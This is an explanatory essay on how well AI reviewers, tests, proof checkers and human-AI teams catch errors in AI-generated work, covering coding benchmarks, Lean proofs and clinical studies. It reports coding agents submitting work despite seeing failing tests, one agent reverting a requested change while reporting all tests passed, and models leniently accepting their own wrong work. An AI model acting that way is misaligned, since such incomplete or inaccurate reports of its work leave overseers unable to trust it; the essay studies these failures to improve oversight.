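Much of the improvement in the exchange between Claude and Codex seems to come from Claude being the better programmer. Claude passed 106 of the 116 problems when it wrote the programs itself and 104 when it reviewed Codex's drafts. It had to return a complete program in both cases, so as a reviewer it may largely have solved the problems from scratch. Having Codex write and Claude review cost about 44 cents per problem, compared with 23 cents for Claude alone. A team with both models would have done better on these problems to have Claude write the programs.

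A second attempt can help even without a second model. When Codex reviewed its own drafts, the number of problems solved rose by a net 15, compared with 21 when Claude reviewed them. Codex took an average of 39 seconds to write a program, less than half as long as Claude, so it may just have needed more time. Xiang and colleagues did not ask Codex to spend longer on its first draft, or to solve the problem again without seeing that draft. Either test would have shown how much of the gain came from reviewing the draft.

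The exchange is only a weak test of whether a different model is more independent. Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 failures, while Codex repaired 21. Each model repaired three of Claude's ten failures. If Claude were much worse at finding its own errors, Codex might have repaired more of them than Claude did. But Claude is the stronger programmer, so its skill could hide some difficulty with its own mistakes, and ten failures are too few to settle the question.

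A better experiment would use several models of similar ability and have each one examine equally hard errors from every model's actual work, including its own. Each model would also solve the same tasks from scratch, to show how much the draft and its author matter. None of these experiments does all of this, so their results don't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefits of using a better model and making another attempt.

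*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) compares the effects of changing reviewers, collecting more votes and giving reviewers better evidence. Only better evidence consistently improved the review of agents' patches across the models tested. When its evidence did not include official test results, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the bad patches in one set and wrongly rejected 62% of the good ones. When the results were included, it caught every bad patch and rejected no good ones. Official test results are close to an answer key, so the perfect score is an upper limit on how much evidence can help a reviewer. The same model reviewed the patches both times, so neither its ability nor its independence from the author can explain the improvement.

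## Tests, machine-checked proofs and other evidence from outside the reviewer

A test with a known answer can reveal a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares with the author, because the answer doesn't depend on what either of them believes. Rereading will not reveal it. In the missile-launch experiment, where many agents chose the wrong circle, a single test case with an obtuse triangle and its correct result would have exposed the mistake even to a reviewer who had made it.

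### Twenty requests without a check

Cuadron and Gupta measured what happens when coding agents have no such evidence. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A model wrote each request from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point, and models from three families had to agree that the description was sufficient. The agent sees the request but not the tests. It starts each request in a new conversation, with the code as it stood after the previous request, and submits when it believes it has finished. A separate program then runs the hidden tests without telling the agent the result, and the next request follows whether or not they pass. A silent miss is a submission that fails the tests for its own request.

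The ten agents completed about 95% of requests when they started from the developers' own code. But when they worked alone through chains of 20 requests, their final code passed every hidden test in an average of 51% of chains, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Opus 5.5. Small failure rates compound over a chain, so an agent that fails 3% of requests has only a 54% chance of completing 20 without a failure.

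An undetected mistake also makes the next request more likely to fail. Cuadron and Gupta found that after a single silent miss, the failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points, excluding failures left over from the miss. They found little sign that this happens because agents write code that is hard to build on. When the existing code had passed the hidden tests, agents completed the next request almost as often on their own code as on code written by developers, with an average difference of about one percentage point.

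Difficult requests tend to follow one another, which explains part of that rise. To account for this, three models attempted the same requests starting from the developers' code. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed 6% of the requests when it started from the developers' code and 25% after a silent miss. GPT-6 Astra failed 13.5% and 28.5%, respectively. Claude Fable 5 failed 13% and 22%, a difference that could be due to chance.

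### Why the agents did not notice

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%). In a sample of 300 silent misses from earlier runs, at least 43 agents submitted despite having seen a failure in a test that later failed in the hidden grading.

The most common first failure in a chain was to break something that already worked. In one case, GPT-5.6 was working on cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels a programmer puts above a function to change how the program treats it. Each had to work alone, and GPT-5.6 built them correctly. Request 9, in a new conversation, was to make the three work together. GPT-5.6 saw in the project's history that the decorators were new, concluded that there was no earlier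 behaviour to preserve, and rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone.

GPT-5.6 then tested the combined form, saw all 41 visible application tests pass, and submitted. The hidden test for request 9 also passed. Only two hidden tests from request 8 failed, exposing the damage. Four other agents, from three companies, broke the same two tests on their first attempts, while the remaining five completed the request.

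### Asking another agent to judge the result

Cuadron and Gupta then tested whether a reviewer could replace the hidden tests. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten agents and paired each with a correct one that the same agent had written for the same request in another attempt. All ten models reviewed the whole set without knowing which agent had written each implementation, and they could write and run tests. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for accepting everything.

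| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Each pair had one correct and one wrong implementation, and every reviewer judged both correctly in fewer than a quarter of the pairs, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each implementation. The reviewers did worse than chance because they usually gave both versions the same verdict. Their own tests seldom helped, because they passed the correct version and failed the wrong one in only 2% to 13% of pairs.

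Some reviewers were also much easier on their own work, even with the author's name hidden. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other agents'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so missing their own errors doesn't fully explain the difference. They may have been objecting to any reading of the request that differed from theirs. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong work and 75% of other agents'.

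Some of the hidden tests are faulty. The agents failed 4,787 requests on their first attempts, and a model that re-examined the doubtful cases attributed 795 of these failures to the tests, usually because a test was stricter than the request or contradicted it. Some of the work that reviewers accepted but the tests rejected may therefore have been acceptable. But if faulty tests accounted for a similar share of the rejected work that was reviewed, about one in six, they could not explain why several reviewers accepted more than nine in ten of those implementations.

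### One message that the work is wrong

In another version of the experiment, an agent that left hidden tests failing received a message saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to make repairs before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains ranging from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The agent made the repairs in a new conversation, without its record of the original work, and they also raised the share of chains in which it broke a working test by 3 to 9 points.

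The message itself seems to have made the difference. In related runs that kept the original conversation, five models repaired 29% to 45% of their silent misses after receiving the message, whereas restarting on the same broken code without a message did not help. Models failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful one, although the mistakes they could repair may have been less serious.

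The models repaired more of their misses when the evidence was more specific. When the message also named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% of its misses in one round instead of 30%, and Kimi K3 repaired 47% instead of 29%. Repeating the message without the test names took about three rounds to repair as many, and over 40% of the misses remained after eight rounds.

A real user would not have hidden tests and would sometimes complain about correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated these mistaken complaints by rejecting correct submissions at random. When they rejected one in ten, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra lost at most two points of completion, and about 98% of the needless repairs left the work passing. When they rejected half, most of the benefit disappeared. These runs kept the original conversation, and needless repairs did more damage in new conversations. Even so, a user who tries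 each feature before asking for the next can provide useful evidence without reading the code or always being right.

### Tests that copy the author's mistake

A model that writes tests after writing the code may base the expected answers on what the code does. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in Java. A function should compare two pieces of text character by character, but the faulty version uses a built-in equality check, which can return false for identical text stored in two different forms. A model wrote a test that expected false when it was given the faulty version and true when it was given the correct one.

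In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had written for three sets of programming tasks. For each task, they kept the program whose fault was hardest to expose. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults. Tests that they wrote in a new conversation, from the task description alone, detected 25%.

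Showing a model both the description and the code was barely better than showing it the code alone. Asking it to reason first, or to question its own tests afterwards, did not close the gap. The tests written from the description were not more numerous overall and did not run noticeably more of the code. They often triggered the faulty behaviour less, yet they detected more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues did not directly check the tests' expected answers, but this pattern suggests that tests written after the code often triggered the fault and still passed.

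If a model writes the tests before the code, mistakes in the code cannot carry over into the tests, but the model may still misread the description both times. It may also invent requirements. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a request alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the resulting sets of tests. A model's tests are still worth running. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that older models' programs passed the models' own tests far more often than the official ones, but some programs failed the models' own tests, and those failures exposed real errors.

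### Tests that people wrote

Tests written by people can also miss errors, because a developer who fixes a problem usually tests that fix and does not try to anticipate every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. It first added tests for relevant code that no test examined, then generated plausible but incorrect patches and added tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

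These stricter tests can also reject correct work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes how the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks initially required particular details of the official fix. The team revised or removed those tests before reporting its results.

When Shen and colleagues rechecked 90 of the resulting labels for their study of reviewer effort, they still had to change 11. Seven patches had failed only because a test required a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, and another had failed because the test was broken. The other three patches were wrong, but no test had exposed them. Tests can therefore accept wrong patches and reject correct ones, just as a reviewer can. Their advantage is that people can inspect each test, correct it and run it again on every later change.

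### What a proof checker guarantees

Tests try particular inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps, definitions and a few basic axioms, whoever wrote the proof. For errors of logic, this check is about as independent as possible, because Lean is no more likely to accept an invalid step when the author and reviewer both find it convincing.

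The checker made it possible to trust a very large AI-written proof quickly. On 8 September 2026, Quanta Magazine reports, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a fluid that starts at rest and whose velocity grows without limit in a finite time, while its kinetic energy stays bounded. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it. The files are public, so anyone can repeat the check.

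People still have to confirm that the formal theorem states the result they have in mind. For example, OpenAI's construction includes an external force, since a fluid at rest needs one to start moving. The version of the official problem that OpenAI proved allows this force. Someone who thought the result was about a fluid with no external force would misunderstand a theorem that Lean had checked correctly.

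Translating a statement into Lean can also change its meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. One version is faithful. Another omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes it false and therefore impossible to prove. The third requires only that for each point there be some point where the function is at least as large, which is true of any function because the two points can be the same. Lean would accept a proof of this version, even though it doesn't establish that a maximum exists. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning.

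Software can find some of these faults by searching for counterexamples or for statements that are trivially true. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that finding many of them still requires understanding what the statement means. Before OpenAI's announcement, someone had claimed a different Navier–Stokes proof using a published Lean version of the problem. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Tomas Skrivan recalled that AI had generated most of that version. He judged it to be wrong and asked whether experts had checked it. If he was right, a valid proof of that version would leave the original problem open.

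### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

Even if the final theorem is right, the argument that people read may not be the one that Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean files and found such mismatches. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order by using four more derivatives of another function. The closest result in Lean needs five more, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. A later bound on the effect of pressure also differs in its formula and proof.

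Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean files prove the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper's estimates are wrong. But Lean has not confirmed the stronger estimate in the paper, so a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere still has to check the written argument.

In a smaller example, an error disappeared when a model translated a proof into Lean. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, while the supposed factorisation equals −1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Because the model had repaired the mistake, Lean's acceptance did not show whether the original proof was correct. If the only goal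 is a proof that Lean accepts, nothing requires the model to preserve a faulty argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, a problem harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Their result concerns all possible texts, so it does not prevent people from checking one particular statement. For someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, checking its statement is much less work than checking a proof of more than a hundred pages.

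### Deciding what to ask for

Software has the same gap between a specification and its purpose. A reader's comment under the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) explains that formal verification can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. At Moonwell, code that left out the conversion from ether to dollars would have passed a proof check if the specification had left it out too. The commenter adds that specifications are easier to revise when proofs take less work, which should narrow the gap in practice.

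Existing tests may also check for behavior that the developers no longer want. In BOBA-Bench, Claude Fable 5 worked on lkml, a Python library whose developers had decided to remove a colon from part of its output. The agent made that change correctly at request 2, but two old tests still required the colon. Two requests later, in a new conversation, the agent noticed that those tests failed. It put the colon back, although the new request had not mentioned it, and reported that all 87 tests passed. The old tests contradicted the earlier request, and the agent could not determine which one the developers now wanted by running tests.

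Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests do not measure whether code is readable or fit for everyday use. A program can pass all of them and still be so badly organised that the next programmer struggles to change it. A shop can write a test to check whether an order of exactly €100 qualifies for free delivery, but someone still has to judge whether the offer will bring in enough customers to pay for itself.

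## Experiments in which people and AI judge the same cases

Hospitals and software teams that use AI to check work usually keep a person checking too, hoping for complementarity, meaning that the two together are more accurate than either alone. To test for this, researchers need to measure the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same cases. Many experiments don't measure the AI alone, so they can show that AI makes people more accurate, but not that the two together are more accurate than the AI alone.

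### The combination against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, so that they could average results from experiments that used different kinds of score. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (g = −0.23).

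The combination of people and AI outperformed both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
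| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but part of the pattern comes from how far behind the AI people started. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by only 9 on the birds. The hotel reviews still count as a failure because people started 18 points behind the AI, so the 14-point gain left the combination less accurate than the AI alone. As AI systems improve, people will start far behind them on more tasks.

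Most of these experiments used older systems that classify images or predict outcomes, not today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. They found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

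Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where the two handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers for this second analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from a different model family check more, but they acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors.

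### Opportunity and risk

How much a particular person and a particular AI could gain from each other depends on how often one is right where the other is wrong. An average over hundreds of experiments doesn't show this. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the opportunity as the share of cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, and the risk as the share where the reverse is true. In the paper's experiment, human raters and Anthropic's model Sonnet answered the same 3,957 questions.

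| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Imagine a perfect chooser who always picks the right answer if either party has it. The chooser fails only on the 22.0% of questions that both got wrong, and so scores 78.0%. There are two ways to reach that figure:

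perfect chooser's accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity = person's accuracy + risk

The chooser therefore gains 12.7 points over Sonnet and 15.5 points over the raters. The gain over the more accurate party is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, because the other party has fewer of its errors to correct.

A real chooser will sometimes replace a right AI answer with a wrong human one, much as a model that revises its own work changes some right answers to wrong ones. With the figures in the table, switching improves accuracy only if the chooser is more than 1.2 times as likely to switch on an opportunity case as on a risk case. The required ratio rises quickly when the AI is much more accurate than the people.

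### A gain of 0.4 points

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public questions that called for specialist knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents or detecting deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the majority answer among the people was right 49.9% of the time, and the model's answer was right 68.9% of the time.

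The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Since the people scored 19 points lower than the model, the model must have been right and the people wrong on about 28%. To match the model's accuracy, someone choosing between the two answers would have to be more than three times as likely to switch from the model's answer to the people's in the first kind of case as in the second.

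Xu and colleagues tried several rules for choosing between the model's answer and the people's, all based on how confident the model and the people were. One rule keeps the model's answer unless the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The best rules reached 69.3% accuracy, 0.4 points above the model alone. That is about four more right answers on 952 questions, and the experiment was far too small to distinguish such a gain from luck. The rules had little room to improve on the model because they kept its answer on 93% to 99% of the questions.

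Human correction of the model was most promising on the deception questions. In one set, people recognised attempts at social manipulation, while the model was better at recognising technical threats. But on these questions the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so a rule based on its confidence could not identify which cases to hand over to people.

### People and models on safety questions

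Several of the same researchers then worked with Shi on tasks that matter for supervising AI systems, such as deciding whether a robot's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. They drew questions from eight datasets, recruited 416 crowd workers, collected at least three answers to each question, and took the most common one as the raters' answer.

The researchers chose difficult tasks, on which a model's accuracy was below 70%, and rejected several on which AI was already right more than 95% of the time. The opportunity of 12.7% therefore applies to questions chosen to leave room for improvement. It would be smaller on easier tasks, since an AI that is right 96% of the time leaves at most 4% of cases to correct.

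The raters complemented a model better than a second model did. On the test questions, the correlation between the raters' errors and a model's was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Always choosing the correct answer when either the raters or one of the models had it would have given 78% to 79% accuracy on these questions, compared with 74.9% when choosing between the two models. This is some of the most direct evidence that people and models make different mistakes, but the raters' errors were still far from independent of the models'. The raters and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of all the questions, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent.

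Using confidence to choose between human and model answers again gained nothing on average. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing, each with several rules for choosing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the chosen answers scored on average 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever did better.

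The models' confidence was of some use in telling right answers from wrong ones. If one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers are picked at random, its confidence is higher in the right one about 73% of the time. But choosing between the model and a person also requires knowing whether the person would do any better, and people often get the same questions wrong. Rescaling the model's confidence so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time doesn't help much, because it leaves the answers in much the same order and so makes it no easier to tell which are wrong.

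### What happens when people see the AI's answer

More often, people see the AI's work and then decide for themselves. Shi and colleagues tested two versions of this. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each but no confidence levels. In the other, Gemini broke the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

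| Raters' accuracy | All questions | Questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| With Gemini's partly completed questions | 64.5% | 21.8% |

The model's help hardly changed the raters' overall accuracy, but it made them much less useful as a check on the model. On the questions that the model got right, the raters improved by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's help, the share of all questions that the raters got right and the model got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Even someone who always chose the correct answer when either the rater or Sonnet had it would then have reached only about 72% accuracy.

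Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying models, and 16% on questions about which reply a person had preferred. Picking from the list at random would have done better. The raters couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's favourite, so either its reasons for the wrong answer were persuasive or the same answer would have appealed to them anyway.

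The comparison has two weaknesses. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, with no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed. Only 11 people judged the robots' plans without help, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted groups. The models that assisted people also could not search the web, while the models scored on their own answers could search on two sets of factual questions. On one of those sets, Sonnet's suggestions lowered the raters' accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because the suggestions were worse than the answers Sonnet gives when it can search.

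Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. Seeing the answers therefore didn't make people worse at correcting the model's errors, but it mostly led them to adopt right answers that the model already had.

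Breaking a task into parts can also leave out the part that matters. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, GPT-5-mini might divide a conversation about gardening into questions about the advice and omit whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, which was what the person had to judge. People who worked through the parts got no better at detecting deception.

### Automation bias and anchoring

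Automation bias was a concern in aviation long before it became one in AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Errors of omission are probably the greater danger in code review, because the human reviewer may stop looking if an AI reviewer has no comments on a change.

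Anchoring is a related habit in which people shift their judgement towards a figure or answer they have already seen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it by comparing pathology experts' own assessments with the ones they made after seeing an AI's. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, the experts averaged 0.51. Moving halfway is reasonable if the AI is about as reliable as the expert, because averaging two estimates cancels some of the error in each. But the experts moved towards the AI's figure whether it was better or worse than their own, and they moved further when short of time.

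*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing to override the AI, but they still admitted ignorance less often than people without AI advice. Such admissions help a team identify the cases that need someone else's attention.

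Training and experience help only partly. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who had learned about AI's limitations diagnosed cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. Those given only correct advice scored 84.9%, and those given some incorrect advice scored 14 points lower. Both groups had AI, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

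*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy was much lower when AI gave them wrong advice than when they worked without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but that very experienced radiologists also do so.

People are also poor judges of whether the AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting an AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, which suggests they could tell that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better.

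### Judging first and seeing the AI's answer afterwards

People can add something to an AI's judgement only if they make different errors from it and someone can tell whom to trust when they disagree. People's errors become more like the AI's once they have seen its answer, so it seems wise for them to form their own judgement first. In many experiments, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains, the participant answers, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers can then count how often the advice corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a right answer wrong.

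Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, gathered seven studies of clinicians who judged each case first. They prove that for the combination to beat the AI, the person must be right more often than wrong when overruling it, provided that a person who agrees with the AI never changes the answer. The last two columns of this table come from their published counts.

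| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
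| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

In the last three studies, the only ones where the clinicians outperformed the AI, the final decision outperformed both. Campagner and colleagues call the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest a different explanation. In those four studies, clinicians whose first answer was right kept it 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. They did worse than the AI because they also kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

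That is nearly the opposite of automation bias. However, five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and the one with the largest gain used only twelve X-ray images.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same stubbornness in a larger set of more than 41,000 decisions, drawn from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. When people were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. They kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them.

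Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's therefore seems to help people correct the AI's mistakes, but also to make them ignore much of its good advice. The better order should depend on how accurate the AI is and which mistakes matter most.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared how doctors did when they saw an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Seventy doctors worked through written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Once both analyses were in, the AI set out where they agreed and differed. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The three-point difference could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw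 the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

The AI alone averaged 87%, so neither order produced complementarity. When the AI is that accurate, anything that makes doctors follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores. The trial included too few cases where the AI was badly wrong to show how each order affects doctors' ability to catch its errors.

Even so, both orders compare well with giving doctors a chatbot and no particular procedure. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested that approach in an earlier trial with 50 doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

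Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' answers influenced the AI. As with the pharmacist and the nurse, a second opinion is independent only if the reviewer hasn't seen the first. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the conversation before the AI gave what was meant to be an independent analysis. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

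Evidence from other medical studies is less clear about whether clinicians should write down their own assessment before seeing the AI's. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other, but that result doesn't show which assessment should come first.

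### Who settles a disagreement

Someone who has just committed to an answer is poorly placed to settle a disagreement with the AI, so Berger and Analytis's team tested a procedure that lets a second person settle it. The first person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, the second person judges the case without seeing the AI's advice, and that answer is final. The outcome is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI.

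In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received the advice changed their own minds. But the procedure needed a second person for 22% to 49% of the cases, and the people with advice had no such extra help in the comparison. The researchers also calculated the results from answers that people had already given, so the study does not show how the procedure works in a busy clinic.

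The procedure is weaker at catching the AI's errors, because both people have to be right to overrule it. If each person were right on 70% of the cases the AI gets wrong, independently of the other, the procedure would avoid the AI's error only 49% of the time, compared with 70% for one person working alone. In the ten datasets, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with advice when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital that keeps a doctor on the task mainly to catch rare but dangerous AI errors might reasonably prefer a procedure that catches more of them, even if its average accuracy is lower.

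People may also get better at settling disagreements themselves if they find out who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis. Only ten included experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. Among the experiments in which the AI explained its advice, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the two alone when they weren't given the correct answers (g = −0.31), and seemed to do better when they were (g = 0.3).

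The second estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero, and no experiment in the collection varied only the feedback. The idea is still plausible, because an explanation is of little use to someone who has never learned which kinds of explanation go with right answers. Reviewers rarely get this feedback on the errors they miss.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, against known answers. A good record is evidence that a particular way of working is reliable for a particular task, but little is known about how well such a record holds after the AI is updated or its users change their habits.

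## Trials of AI as a reader of screening mammograms

Breast screening is one of the few kinds of review in which researchers eventually learn about many of the reviewers' mistakes. In most European programmes, two people read each mammogram. If they call a woman back, further examination and a biopsy can show whether she has cancer. If they clear her and she is diagnosed with cancer before her next screening, doctors record it as an interval cancer. Not every interval cancer is a reading error, because some fast-growing tumours were not visible at the screening.

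Screening researchers use "recall" to mean calling a woman back. They use "sensitivity" for the share of cancers that readers find, which is called "recall" for other reviewers. "Specificity" is the share of women without cancer whom the readers clear. Screening typically finds cancer in five to eight women per thousand, so a trial needs tens of thousands of participants.

The two readers in double reading are less independent than the term suggests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined five British screening services, and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

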